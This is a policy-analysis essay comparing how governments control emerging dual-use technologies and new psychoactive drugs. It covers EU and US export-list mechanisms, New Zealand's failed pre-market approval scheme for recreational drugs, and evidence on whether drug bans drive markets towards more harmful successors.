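The EU has a common list of dual-use items, but member states may add national entries for reasons of public security or human rights. A company refused a licence in one country might therefore be able to export the same product through a subsidiary in another. EU law partly addresses this by letting any member state require licences for items on another's list once the Commission has published a compilation of the national lists, but member states don't have to use this power. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation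 of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission published the first compilation in October 2023 and another in July 2026. Table.Media's *Fragmented EU export control regime hinders companies* (2024) described member states as updating their lists with little coordination.

The Commission wanted to put the blocked items on the common list, but Article 17 of the EU's dual-use regulation lets it amend the list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted as members of international control groups. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated this as enough, stating in its memorandum to *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) that its power includes commitments that Wassenaar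 has not yet added to its own list.

This reading stretches the article. It treats something Wassenaar rejected as a Wassenaar commitment, and Cyprus, which is in the EU, isn't one of Wassenaar's 42 members. But Parliament and the Council each had two months to object, and neither did. The control took effect on 15 November 2025, almost 22 months after the White Paper raised the problem and just under six months after the member states' message.

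These were the first emerging-technology items added to the EU list without the agreement of the multilateral groups, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. They include quantum computers, chip-making equipment, advanced computing chips and additive manufacturing equipment. Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* reports that the UK planned similar controls.

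The EU used the same method again in its September 2026 update, which combined what Wassenaar and two other groups had agreed in 2025 with further commitments by member states (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential*, 2026). The additions included equipment for cleaning single wafers and for inspecting the masks used in the most advanced chip-making. Britain's next revision was due on 1 December, according to the official notice reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026).

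### The US holding class, 0Y521

The United States created a faster route in April 2012, ten years before the veto became a problem. BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) set up a temporary class, 0Y521, for items that seemed to need control but fitted no existing entry. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Publishes Final Regulation Creating 0Y521 ECCNs*, the Y is replaced by A for hardware, B for test equipment, C for materials, D for software or E for technology.

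BIS can use the class if it decides, with the State and Defense Departments, that an item gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy justifies a control. It can make the control effective on the day it publishes the rule, and it doesn't need to show an imminent hazard, which the DEA must do to issue an emergency drug order.

The control lasts one year, and BIS can extend it twice, by a year each time, if the US government has proposed a multilateral control to the relevant international group. Hunton's *Department of Commerce Announces New Export Classification* adds that further extension is possible in special circumstances. If nothing replaces the entry before it expires, the item falls into the residual class, EAR99, whose items need no licence for most destinations.

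BIS has used the class for at least five groups of items.

| Item | Added | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biosensor systems, with their software and technology | March 2013 | The ordinary three-year limit passed in 2016 |
| Folding-wing systems for jet aircraft | 2014 | Wassenaar agreed on an entry for the development technology |
| XBS epoxy, which hides electronic parts from X-ray and similar imaging | 2016 | The ordinary limit passed in 2019 |
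| Targets for producing tritium, a material used in nuclear weapons | 2016 | BIS moved them to a permanent entry in 2018 |
| Software that trains neural networks to analyse geospatial images | January 2020 | BIS extended the entry after a year; the ordinary limit passed in January 2023 |

The folding-wing case went as planned. The United States acted first, made a proposal, and got a control that other exporters would share.

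The geospatial entry had worse timing. BIS listed the software on 6 January 2020, and the pandemic then stopped Wassenaar's normal meetings. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) describes the plenary of November and December 2022 as the first since 2019. It was the only plenary in the entry's ordinary three-year period, and it ended about five weeks before the period ran out. By then Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made agreement even harder.

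The entry was also very narrow. It covered software for training a neural network to find objects in satellite images and 3D scans, but only if the software did four things: give the user a graphical interface for picking out examples, adjust those examples for scale, colour and rotation, train the network on them, and find matching objects by their rotational pattern. A developer could avoid the entry by leaving out the graphical interface. BIS had probably learnt from the intrusion-software protests how much a broad entry could harm ordinary programmers. An entry this narrow avoids that harm, but only because it covers very little software.

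BIS controlled advanced chips in 2022 and quantum computers in 2024 through national entries with no expiry date, rather than the temporary 0Y521 classification. That classification is meant for cases where the United States can persuade a multilateral group to adopt a control within about three years, which Russia's veto had made unlikely for those items.

### Catch-all controls

Governments can also restrict unlisted items because of what the buyer will do with them. Under Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation, an exporter needs a licence for any item, however ordinary, if the authorities tell him that it may be intended for one of three uses:

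- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles to deliver them
- military use in a country under an arms embargo
- parts for military goods that someone exported illegally

An exporter who knows of such a use must report it and wait for a decision. Member states can extend this duty to exporters who have grounds to suspect one. The European Commission's *Information Note* (2026) collects national measures under the article. A separate article covers unlisted surveillance technology that buyers may use for repression or serious human rights abuses.

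Like effect-based drug laws, these rules apply to a new product from its first day on sale. However, they require officials to establish the buyer's intended use, which a laboratory can't test the way it can test whether a powder is psychoactive. The same pump could be meant for a dairy or a weapons plant, so officials have to rely on intelligence about the buyer, which the exporter often lacks. A buyer can evade the rules by using a front company in a third country unless someone traces the connection.

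The United States has similar rules and can invoke them by writing to a single company. On 26 August 2022 it told Nvidia that exports of its A100 and H100 chips to China would need a licence. The general rule followed on 7 October, so the letter let officials act six weeks earlier. Even without the letter, the listing would have been fast by Wassenaar's standards.

However, a letter binds only the company that receives it. Competitors may not know about the restriction and may sell the buyer an equivalent product in good faith. The public, including researchers who might notice a mistake, may never see the reasons. Catch-all controls are therefore most useful for a known buyer or for the weeks before a published entry takes effect.

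| Control | How soon it can start | Whom it binds | How exporters find out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wassenaar entry | 6 to 12 months after the plenary | Exporters in every state that adopts it | Published text |
| EU-only entry | About 6 months after member states agree | Exporters in 27 states | Published text |
| US 0Y521 entry | On publication | Those under US export rules | Published text with an expiry date |
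| Catch-all letter | On receipt | The company addressed | Private letter |

### Acting first and acting alone

The faster controls in this table generally bind fewer suppliers. How much that matters depends on the controlling country's share of supply. If a country makes nine-tenths of the world's supply of a component and other producers can't expand quickly, its controls will hurt the buyer even if no other country adopts them. If it makes a tenth, the buyer will hardly notice, and the country's manufacturers will lose the business.

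Chip-making equipment falls between these cases. American, Japanese and Dutch companies dominate different steps of the process, so the US controls of October 2022 had an immediate effect but left gaps. The Dutch controls took effect only in September 2023. China's share of system sales at ASML, the main Dutch manufacturer, rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. Part of the increase came from old orders, but Chinese customers also had months of warning and good reason to stock up. An emergency listing doesn't prevent stockpiling if it covers only one of several suppliers.

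The United States has tried to reduce the cost to its exporters by rewarding countries that adopt equivalent controls. Its September 2024 rule on quantum and other technologies lets companies export many of the listed items to those countries without a licence. This gives other governments a reason to copy the entry without requiring anyone's consent at Wassenaar. A more coercive option is the MATCH Act, a bill that, according to SIPRI, aims to extend US restrictions on chip-making equipment to partner countries' exports. SIPRI reports warnings that the bill would probably fail unless the United States resumed negotiating with those countries.

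Unilateral controls can also provoke retaliation. SIPRI describes China as having used its controls on critical minerals to respond first to US technology restrictions and later to tariffs. When a government adopts a control alone, the target can more easily present it as trade policy, which may be accurate once governments start bargaining over controls. A Wassenaar entry is harder to dismiss because it applies to no particular country and 42 governments have accepted its technical justification. However, requiring all of them to agree also allows a member at war with another to block an entry.

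The cost to exporters is probably significant, but it is hard to measure. EU countries authorised dual-use exports worth €77.6 billion in 2024, about 3% of the EU's goods exports, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). That figure leaves out orders that companies lost while waiting for a licence or never sought. Europe's quantum industry has asked for faster licensing, including easier exports to South Korea, but *Quantum Export Controls* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that the industry's paper contains no data on how long licences take.

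## Approval before sale: New Zealand's Psychoactive Substances Act

In July 2013 New Zealand adopted the *Psychoactive Substances Act 2013*, which bans every recreational psychoactive product unless the maker has shown that it poses "no more than a low risk of harm". A new drug therefore stays illegal while officials assess it. Under export controls, by contrast, a manufacturer can usually export a new machine freely until officials write an entry that covers it.

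Like the UK's later ban, the Act covers almost anything that can have a psychoactive effect, with similar exemptions. But New Zealand also gave makers a way to get a product approved, because its Parliament wanted a legal market in safer drugs.

### From temporary bans to a reversed default

Shops in New Zealand had openly sold unlisted drugs since the early 2000s, beginning with "party pills" that contained the stimulant BZP. Rychert (2017) estimates in the doctoral thesis *A critical analysis of New Zealand’s Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* that they had sold about five million of these pills by 2004. The government at first let shops keep selling BZP to adults while it prepared quality standards and dose limits, but it banned the drug in 2008, before those rules took effect. Sellers then switched to other pills and to synthetic cannabinoids.

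Listing a drug permanently could take up to two years after the government's expert committee recommended it. To act faster, the government gained the power in August 2011 to ban a drug temporarily by publishing a notice in the official gazette. A ban lasted one year and could be extended for one more. By July 2013 the government had used the power on 22 compounds, according to the Ministry of Health's *Review of the Psychoactive Substances Act 2013* (2018), or on 33, according to Rychert. Shops still had psychoactive products to sell despite the bans. Two years was also too short to assess each drug properly, and the earliest bans were about to expire when Parliament debated the new law.

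The Law Commission, an independent body that reviews New Zealand's laws, had recommended in 2011 that suppliers have to prove a product was safe before selling it. The Ministry of Health's *New regulatory regime for psychoactive substances* (2012) pointed out that at the time there were no limits on the drugs' ingredients, where shops could sell them or how young buyers could be.

### How a product gets approved

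The head of the Ministry of Health, acting as the Psychoactive Substances Regulatory Authority, decides on each product. A committee of up to six experts in fields such as toxicology and neuroscience advises on whether the product could kill people or make them dependent, how likely they are to misuse it, and whether it would appeal to vulnerable groups.

The authority must approve a product if it is satisfied that the risk is low, so officials can't refuse one merely because they dislike recreational drugs. They must refuse a product if they can't tell how risky it is. The Act doesn't define "low risk".

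The authority modelled its evidence requirements on those for medicines. An applicant needs toxicology tests and clinical trials that cover, among other things, how the body processes the drug and whether it is addictive. According to Rychert, the ministry expected the tests to cost NZ$1 million to NZ$2 million per product, and the application fee is another NZ$175,000. The government wanted the industry to pay for the whole scheme, which the Ministry of Health (2014) expected to cost NZ$19.1 million over five years.

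Each approval covers a single formulation, so a maker who wants to sell a stronger version has to apply again. For five years, the authority can't use an applicant's confidential data to decide another application, which stops rivals from relying on that applicant's trials.

Companies also need licences to import, manufacture, research or sell these drugs. Only specialist shops can sell approved products, and only to adults. The authority publishes a register of the products it has approved or refused, and can withdraw an approval if it has reasonable grounds to think the product poses more than a low risk.

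On paper, this design does well on several of the tests for a controlled list. It has no listing lag, it covers every new substance that replaces a banned one, and companies rather than officials pay for the evidence. A seller of party drugs can check the register to find out what is legal. The legal status of products such as herbal remedies is less clear because, as Rychert found, the Act's definition overlaps with the laws on medicines and dietary supplements.

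### Selling first, testing later

When the Act came into force, officials had not yet written the regulations for full applications, so it let some existing products stay on sale in the meantime. This allowance was a fairly late addition to the bill, according to *The New Zealand ´psycho´ psychoactive substances legislation* (2015), published by the International Drug Policy Consortium (IDPC). The approval process needed companies to apply, and its designers feared that none would be left to do so if the whole trade became illegal overnight.

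A product qualified for interim approval, without having to pass any safety tests, if it had been lawfully on sale for the previous three months and had attracted no significant reports of harm.

| | Before the Act | Interim market | After 8 May 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products on legal sale | 200 to 300 | 47 at first | None |
| Shops | 3,000 to 4,000 | About 150 | None |

Forty of the 47 products were smoking blends containing synthetic cannabinoids. Their clean records were weak evidence of safety, because nobody had been systematically recording harm by brand. Some people in the industry told Rychert that these blends were stronger than the ones the government had already banned.

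The Ministry of Health had promised in *Psychoactive Substances Act now law* (2013) that it could remove a product immediately if reports of harm were confirmed. The authority withdrew five products in January 2014 (*Revocation of Approvals of Psychoactive Products*, New Zealand Gazette, 2014) and six more in early May. But it judged brands rather than ingredients. A blend called WTF, with 24 milligrams of the cannabinoid 5F-PB-22 per gram, lost its approval, while Tai High Purple Passion, with 60 milligrams per gram, stayed on sale.

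The authority also had poor information. One doctor told Rychert that in a survey of emergency physicians, 70% of the 53 who replied didn't know how to report a reaction. Quality control could even make products stronger. A manufacturer said that one of his blends contained about half the dose on its label. He said officials told him to raise it to the stated dose, although people had already complained that it was too strong.

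### The end of the interim market

When about 95% of the shops closed, their customers went to the few that remained. Queues formed outside these shops, and residents who had expected the Act to ban these drugs thought it had legalised them. People Rychert interviewed described one shop that stayed open all night and others that gave customers credit until their next welfare payment. The Act didn't restrict prices or opening hours. It let local councils restrict where shops could operate, but only five of the 71 councils had adopted a policy by the time the interim market ended.

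On 27 April 2014 the minister responsible, Peter Dunne, announced that he would remove every product. His reason, according to IDPC's *U-turn in New Zealand legal highs regulations* (2014), was that officials could not link the severe reactions to particular products. But the authority had already withdrawn five specific products because of harm it attributed to them. Public anger and the election due that September probably also influenced the decision.

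Parliament passed the amendment urgently, and it took effect on 8 May. It cancelled the interim approvals and the shops' licences, and required the authority to recall the products. It also stopped the authority from processing new applications until the regulations were ready.

The same amendment changed the rules on evidence. The 2013 Act had allowed animal tests when there was no suitable alternative. Opponents held marches, objecting especially to tests on dogs, and more than 40,000 people signed a petition. Ministers considered allowing tests only on rodents and rabbits but chose a complete ban. The expert committee must now ignore animal trial results unless an overseas trial shows that the product is too risky.

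### No approved products

Companies have been able to apply for full approval since 3 November 2014, when the regulations described in the Ministry of Health's *The purpose of the Act* came into force. The ministry's review found no approved products four years later, and its website for the regulator stated that nobody had applied for approval. No product appears to have received full approval since.

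The review required by the Act concluded that the law "has not achieved its purpose" and could not work as intended while the animal-testing rule remained. The rule is still in the version of the Act in force from July 2026. The Borrin Foundation's *Safer drug laws for Aotearoa New Zealand* (2025) calls the Act promising but "hamstrung to the point of uselessness". That is a fair description of the approval scheme, but the Act still works as a general ban, and courts convict people under it.

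The ban is fairly weak. Importing or making an unapproved drug carries at most two years in prison, and the review noted that the Act gave police less scope for undercover work than the main drug law. In 2019 Parliament brought back temporary bans, as the Ministry of Health's *Interim review of the Misuse of Drugs Amendment Act 2019* (2022) explains. The 2013 Act had been meant to replace such bans. Drugs under a temporary ban count as class C, the lowest of the three classes in the main drug law.

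### Why the scheme failed

One explanation is that the idea was unworkable from the start, because a drug safe enough to approve would not be exciting enough to sell. The interim market gives this some support. It included milder products, such as pills and a blend of kava and caffeine, but industry interviewees said few customers wanted them while strong smoking blends were available. Regulatory staff doubted that any smoked product could count as low risk, which would have ruled out most of the market. Ordinary clinical trials would also provide little evidence about what happens when people binge on a drug or mix it with alcohol.

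The cost of testing is weaker evidence against approval before sale. Officials estimated retail sales of synthetic cannabinoids at NZ$140 million a year during the interim period, or about NZ$3.5 million for each of the 40 blends. A popular product might have earned back the ministry's estimate of its trial costs within a few years, although that estimate looks low for tests modelled on those for medicines.

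However, companies never had a chance to use the scheme as Parliament originally designed it. Six months before they could make a full application, Parliament barred the use of animal tests as evidence in a product's favour. The lack of approvals therefore doesn't show whether the original scheme would have worked.

The mishandled transition better explains the collapse in May 2014. Officials had to write the regulations while licensing shops, monitoring products and defending their decisions in court. Rychert interviewed 30 people involved in or affected by the scheme, including politicians, officials, doctors and sellers, and many blamed the rushed timetable and a shortage of staff. In Newstalk ZB's *Legal high legislation pushed synthetic drugs underground*, she also criticises the lack of thorough consultation. Some interviewees had reasons to blame the process rather than the policy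 or their own products, but the dates support their account. As with BZP, the government allowed sales before its detailed rules were ready and then closed the market before those rules took effect.

The animal-testing rule probably explains why nobody applied after November 2014. The regulations were in place by then, so the bad transition doesn't explain it. The standards the authority adopted call for animal studies of addiction, cancer and harm to unborn children, and many of these tests have no accepted substitutes. The authority itself thought a maker was unlikely to be able to prove low risk without animal studies. Since the authority must refuse a product when it is unsure, a company had little reason to spend millions on an application.

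The rule may not have made approval impossible. Rychert suggests that a drug company could take a failed medicine that happened to have a pleasant effect and submit only its human trials, leaving out the animal tests it had already done for another purpose. But the authority would have had to accept human data alone, and nobody has tested whether it would.

In its review, the ministry also blamed the animal-testing rule, but Newsroom's *Pills and puppies* argues that this conclusion was inevitable because the ministry's job was to assess the Act rather than other ways of reducing harm. Removing the rule would reopen the route to approval, but it would not solve the problem of finding a drug that is both low-risk and popular, or make neighbours more willing to accept the shops.

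Parliament could have foreseen some of this trouble. The only MP to vote against the Act in 2013 did so because of animal testing, and 24 of the 114 written submissions on the bill had called for a complete ban on such testing. A scheme that makes companies prove safety depends on the public accepting the required tests, and many New Zealanders did not accept animal testing for recreational drugs.

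### The illicit market after 2014

Use of synthetic cannabinoids fell at first. Between 2013 and 2014, the share of frequent ecstasy users who had taken them in the past six months dropped from 22% to 6%, and among people who inject drugs it dropped from 21% to 10%. Hospital visits fell when the Act began, rose during the interim period, and fell again after the shops stopped selling. Ending sales therefore probably reduced harm in the short term.

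Dealers then took over part of the trade.

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seizures of synthetic cannabinoids | 105 (part of the year) | 206 | 350 | 501 |
| Weight seized (kg) | 158 | 43 | 218 | 65 |
| People imprisoned under the Act | 7 | 26 | 27 | 43 |

The rising number of seizures suggests a growing market, though police and customs may also have been looking harder. The weights seized are less useful because they combine concentrated powder with finished smoking blends, and a kilogram of powder makes about 20 kilograms of blend. Convictions rose from seven in 2013 to 172 in 2017. Of the people convicted in 2017, 99 were Māori, who make up about a sixth of the population.

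In 2018 the coroner was investigating 40 to 45 deaths since June 2017 that had a provisional link to synthetic cannabinoids. VICE's *At least 40 New Zealanders are dead but synthetics review weeks overdue* (2018) blames the 2014 amendment for driving the drugs onto the black market. The amendment may have contributed to the deaths, since buyers no longer had a label listing the ingredients and officials could no longer recall a dangerous batch. But the deaths began to mount three years after the shops closed, so something else must also have changed. New Zealand's drug intelligence bureau believed some of the drugs on sale by 2018 were more dangerous than those available when Parliament wrote the Act.

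It is also uncertain whether continuing the interim market would have prevented these deaths. Its most popular products were themselves strong synthetic cannabinoids that nobody had tested for safety. A market limited to products that had passed clinical trials might have been much safer, but New Zealand never had one.

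## Whether bans push markets towards more harmful successors

Some critics of drug bans argue that a ban makes drug use more dangerous, as New Zealand's may have done after 2014. Their argument has four steps:

- A ban makes one drug harder to get.
- People still want the effect it gave them.
- Makers switch to a drug that is unlisted or easier to smuggle.
- The new drug is more dangerous than the old one.

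Listing drugs faster would only move buyers to worse drugs sooner if all four steps generally held, but any of them can fail. Some buyers stop buying, and some replacements are so disappointing that nobody reorders them.

### Avoiding the list and saving space

Makers may switch to a new drug to avoid the list or to make smuggling easier. A chemist who wants to avoid the list needs a molecule that no entry covers, which can be stronger or weaker than the old one as long as it sells. A smuggler wants to fit as many doses as possible into each package, and he may not care whether the drug is listed, because he is breaking the law anyway.

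The "iron law of prohibition" is based on the smuggler's motive. Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023) traces the phrase to a 1986 essay on crack by Richard Cowan, who later headed a group that campaigns to legalise cannabis. He wrote that "the more intense the law enforcement, the more potent the drugs will become".

Suppose, for example, that a litre of beer and an eighth of a litre of whiskey contain the same amount of alcohol and each cost $1. If a ban then adds a cost of $2 per litre for hiding either drink, the beer costs $3 and the whiskey $1.25, so drinkers have a good reason to switch to whiskey.

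Something like this happened under American Prohibition, from 1920 to 1933. Thornton (1991), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that the price of beer rose by more than 700% and that of spirits by 270%. By most estimates he cites, Prohibition-era drinks were at least 50% stronger than those sold before or after. (Undark mistakenly gives this as a 150% increase.) He also accepts that people may have bought about 20% less alcohol overall, so stronger drinks did not necessarily mean more harm.

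The best-known modern example is fentanyl replacing heroin in much of North America. Both drugs were already listed, so avoiding the list can't explain the change, but fentanyl's smaller bulk might. One researcher estimated that all the illicit fentanyl entering the United States in 2016 would fit into ten industrial barrels.

But fentanyl has other advantages for a trafficker. Sarah Mars of the University of California, San Francisco, told Undark that it is much cheaper to make than heroin and doesn't depend on poppy fields or the weather. Jonathan Caulkins of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that much of the fentanyl now arrives in 120-milligram pills containing about 2 milligrams of the drug. If space were that important, he argued, traffickers would press the pills after crossing the border.

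Potency can also rise without a ban. Caulkins and Humphreys (2023) note that seized American cannabis averaged no more than 5% THC before 2000, while the cannabis flower in state-licensed shops now averages over 20%. The Prohibition prices suggest that smuggling can still have a large effect on potency, but the tendency has too many exceptions to be called an "iron law".

The two motives need different responses. A class entry removes the reward for inventing another variant within the class, but it does not reduce the difficulty of hiding a package, and stricter enforcement may increase it.

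### Synthetic cannabinoids

The longest series of replacements is among synthetic cannabinoids, where JWH-018 gave way to AM-2201 and then XLR-11 in the American spice trade. The best recent evidence on what came later is British. *Legislating novel psychoactive substances* (Rock, Treble and Copeland, 2026) compares the dates of British, Chinese and UN controls with counts of the drugs that laboratories found in the bodies of people who died between 2007 and 2022. Coroners had reported these deaths to a national programme that covers more than 85% of coroners in England, Wales and Northern Ireland.

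| Drug found after death | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5F-ADB | 50 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5F-MDMB-PICA | 1 | 22 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| MDMB-4en-PINACA | 0 | 11 | 41 | 23 | 7 |
| ADB-BUTINACA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 1 |
| All synthetic cannabinoids | 87 | 63 | 89 | 112 | 14 |

China, where most of these drugs came from, listed 5F-ADB in 2018. The next year the drug was found in almost no British deaths, but by 2020 a rise in deaths involving three related drugs had more than offset the fall. British law gave no reason for the switch, since the 2016 Act already banned the sale of all four. Makers seem to have been avoiding China's list.

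In 2021 China controlled many families of synthetic cannabinoids as classes, and detections in Britain fell from 112 to 14. Delayed coroners' reports probably don't explain the fall, because detections of THC stayed level, at 511 and then 512. Chemists had already found ways round the new definition. Two drugs outside it appeared in 2022, but laboratories detected them only three times in total, so no successor took over, at least in that first year.

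This is still a comparison of dates. Rock and colleagues did no statistical tests because the controls came too close together. The pattern also has exceptions. For example, China listed AB-FUBINACA in 2015, but British laboratories found it more often in each of the next three years.

Germany's class law of November 2016 had a less clear result. It left out cannabinoids with a core of three fused rings, and one of them, Cumyl-PEGACLONE, reached the market within about two weeks. Even so, *"Spice"-related deaths in and around Munich, Germany* reviewed post-mortem cases from 2014 to 2020 and found a clear drop in those positive for synthetic cannabinoids after 2016, although laboratories were testing more bodies.

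*Taking the cat-and-mouse game to the next level* reports interviews with German users, addiction workers and law enforcement officials about the same law. A prosecutor described one large trial in which about 27% of the products contained Cumyl-PEGACLONE. But 40% contained drugs that the older narcotics law already covered, and another 23% contained drugs covered by the new one, so most of that dealer's stock was illegal under one law or the other.

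Couceiro, Luzio and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity of synthetic cannabinoids is increasing along with the regulatory measures*, argue that the successors to controlled synthetic cannabinoids became more dangerous. MDMB-4en-PINACA is consistent with their argument, because it is about three times as potent as JWH-018 according to *New Psychoactive Substances Intoxications and Fatalities during the COVID-19 Epidemic*. It had been on sale since 2017, but seizures rose in 2020 after the UN controlled two related drugs, so in this case the controls shifted the market towards a drug that already existed.

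More potent drugs are dangerous mainly because sellers measure them poorly. A seller can offset higher potency by using less of the drug, but an error of the same size then changes the dose more. If a seller adds 1 milligram too much per dose, a 10-milligram dose is 10% too strong, but a 1-milligram dose is twice as strong as it should be. Synthetic cannabinoids are especially prone to dosing errors because sellers spread them unevenly over plant material.

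Comparing only the first drug in the series with one of the latest is also misleading. European officials were monitoring 209 synthetic cannabinoids by the end of 2020, so somebody can always find a later one that is stronger. A fair test would compare each popular drug with the one it replaced, using figures for harm per user, which the death counts don't provide. German users in the interviews reported that potency had gone both up and down after the 2016 law, depending on the product and the supplier.

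### Mephedrone

The stimulant mephedrone is the best case for the view that a ban can reduce use. It became popular in Britain in 2009, when people could buy it legally online and cocaine and ecstasy were scarce and of poor quality. Britain listed it in April 2010.

According to *An observational study on the sub-acute effects of mephedrone*, the share of people aged 16 to 24 who used mephedrone fell from 4.4% in 2010/11 to 0.5% in 2017. The ban probably contributed, but ecstasy also became easier to get again, and mephedrone may have been partly a fashion. The 2010/11 figure covers some months after the ban, so it isn't a true pre-ban baseline.

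Deaths in which mephedrone was detected followed a different course. In Rock and colleagues' data, they fell from 46 in 2010 to 25 in 2011, then rose slowly to 34 in 2015. They fell to 7 in 2016, after China's large round of listings in October 2015 and around the start of the UK's general ban in May 2016. The two measures came too close together to tell how much each contributed.

Casual users may have stopped while a smaller group kept using mephedrone, which would help reconcile the survey with the deaths. *Mephedrone and Its Metabolites* cites figures from London and south-east England in which men who have sex with men accounted for 68% of mephedrone deaths in 2015. The ban seems to have done little to reduce that group's demand for the drug.

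Sellers tried to replace mephedrone. Some websites kept selling similar substances under new brand names, and *Synthetic Cathinones* counts 26 new related drugs that appeared after the ban. *Trends in Mortality From Novel Psychoactive Substances as “Legal Highs”* reports that deaths from new drugs as a whole fell in 2011 but returned to their earlier level within a year.

None of the new stimulants that appeared after the ban matched mephedrone's peak of 46 detections in a year. Ethylphenidate reached 20 in 2014 and then declined. Mexedrone, a close relative of mephedrone, reached seven in 2016 and one in 2017. The low death counts could mean that these drugs were safer or that few people bought them, but either way they don't fit the claim that successors become increasingly harmful.

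Mephedrone users may instead have gone back to older drugs. Rock and colleagues suggest that the 2016 Act sent users of new stimulants back to cocaine, which may be more toxic than some of the drugs it replaced. Cocaine detections rose from 502 in 2015 to 1,779 in 2022, but they had already more than doubled between 2011 and 2015, before the Act.

People switching back from the new stimulants also can't explain most of the rise in cocaine detections. Detections of cocaine rose by almost 1,300, while all the new stimulants together accounted for only 114 in their worst year. *Deaths from novel psychoactive substances in England, Wales and Northern Ireland* (Deen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier analysis, points out that cocaine was becoming cheaper and purer. Some people probably did switch back, but cocaine would have killed many more people in these years even without the Act.

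### Nitazenes

Nitazenes best support the argument that bans push markets towards more harmful drugs. Some are more potent than fentanyl, and they remained legal in many places when governments controlled fentanyls as a class.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| February 2018 | The United States controls the fentanyl class |
| April 2019 | Estonian police seize isotonitazene |
| May 2019 | China controls the fentanyl class |
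| April 2022 | The Taliban ban opium poppies in Afghanistan |
| 2022 | Authorities in the EU find 380 nitazene tablets |
| 2023 | They find 23,000 |
| 2024 | They find more than 50,000, in ten countries |
| July 2025 | China controls the nitazene class |

The closest study of the switch from fentanyls to nitazenes is EUDA's *Assessing the threat posed by the increased availability, use and harms* (2025), which combines data on seizures, deaths, ambulance calls and used syringes from the three Baltic countries. It concludes that China's 2019 control of fentanyls reduced their supply and the harm from them, and that nitazenes then replaced them in Estonia and Latvia. By 2023, nitazenes were involved in 52% of drug deaths in Estonia and 66% in Latvia. Total drug deaths in Latvia rose from 63 to 154 in a single year, according to EUDA's *Emerging concerns and threats*.

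In Lithuania, by contrast, the main opioid became carfentanil, which probably comes overland from Russia. China's class ban also covered carfentanil, but made little difference to dealers with a supplier elsewhere. So a class ban in one producing country seems to have determined the successor only where dealers bought from that country.

Even in Estonia and Latvia, the timing leaves some doubt about whether China's fentanyl ban caused the shift to nitazenes. The first known Estonian seizure of nitazenes came shortly before the ban took effect, though makers may have been preparing for it. Most of the growth across Europe came three or more years later. Online discussion also increased later. *Insights About Nitazene Use From Self-reported Experiences on Reddit* counted an average of 197 mentions a month from 2019 to 2021 and 584 from 2022 to 2024. If the ban was the main cause, something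 must have delayed its effect.

Rock and colleagues mention one possible explanation for the turn to nitazenes, a shortage of heroin after the Afghan poppy ban. The UN estimates that Afghan cultivation fell 95% in 2023. But EUDA (2026) describes Europe's heroin supply as relatively stable so far, partly because Afghanistan had large stocks of opium. Traffickers might instead have turned to nitazenes because they expected a shortage, but that is harder to test.

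Britain fits the fentanyl explanation less well than the Baltic countries do. Detections of new fentanyls in British deaths fell from 82 in 2017 to 17 in 2018, a year before China's class control. The fall came mainly from the end of a cluster of 51 carfentanil cases, though China had listed carfentanil by name in 2017. Nitazenes appeared in small numbers in 2021 and 2022 and spread widely only from 2023. Reuters reports 195 nitazene deaths in England and Wales in 2024, nearly four times the number the year before. The true number may be higher, because nitazenes break down in blood samples after death.

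In the United States, the 2018 class order gave traffickers little reason to switch to nitazenes, because they already had a cheap supply of ordinary fentanyl from Mexico.

China's 2025 ban set off another round of substitution. Some nitazenes that had been common in Estonia have almost disappeared, according to ERR News' *New strong opioids causing drug deaths in Estonia*, but other strong opioids are replacing them. Deaths in Estonia and Latvia may have passed their peak, though it is too early to know whether the newest opioids will be as deadly.

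### A shortage that made fentanyl weaker

The iron law predicts that pressure on traffickers makes drugs stronger, but the opposite seems to have happened in North America after mid-2023. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* (Vangelov, Reuter and colleagues, 2026) combined American and Canadian government data with Reddit discussions and concluded that a major disruption, possibly linked to Chinese government actions, had hit the fentanyl trade. Fentanyl became both scarcer and weaker. Deaths, which had peaked at about 76,000 in 2023, were running more than a third lower by the end of 2024.

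The comparison with Canada is persuasive because the two countries had very different drug policies but similar declines. The link to China is less certain. Driscoll (2026), in the University of Maryland's account of the study, attributes the shortage to restrictions on precursors, but earlier restrictions of that kind often had only short-lived effects. In a reply, the Cato Institute accepts that a shortage may have contributed but argues that the study gives it too much weight compared with safer drug use and wider access to naloxone.

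Caulkins and Keith Humphreys, who co-wrote the study with others, were already prominent critics of the iron law. That is a reason for other researchers to check the result, but not a reason to dismiss it. If the result is right, traffickers short of fentanyl mostly diluted what they had for more than a year instead of finding something stronger.

Enforcement can also cause harm without changing the potency of drugs. Undark describes a study of Marion County, Indiana, which found more fatal overdoses near the sites of opioid seizures for three weeks afterwards. The researchers suggest that people who lost a regular dealer bought from strangers and misjudged the dose because they didn't know the new supply.

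### What buyers want and what chemists have left

The best-supported step in the argument is that makers switch to unlisted drugs. They have done so repeatedly, sometimes within weeks, particularly when the control applies where they work. There is also good evidence that bans in producing countries make a drug scarcer, but the evidence is weaker for bans where people buy it. The claim that successors are more dangerous has the least support as a general rule. It is plausible for nitazenes and some synthetic cannabinoids, but doubtful for the stimulants that followed mephedrone.

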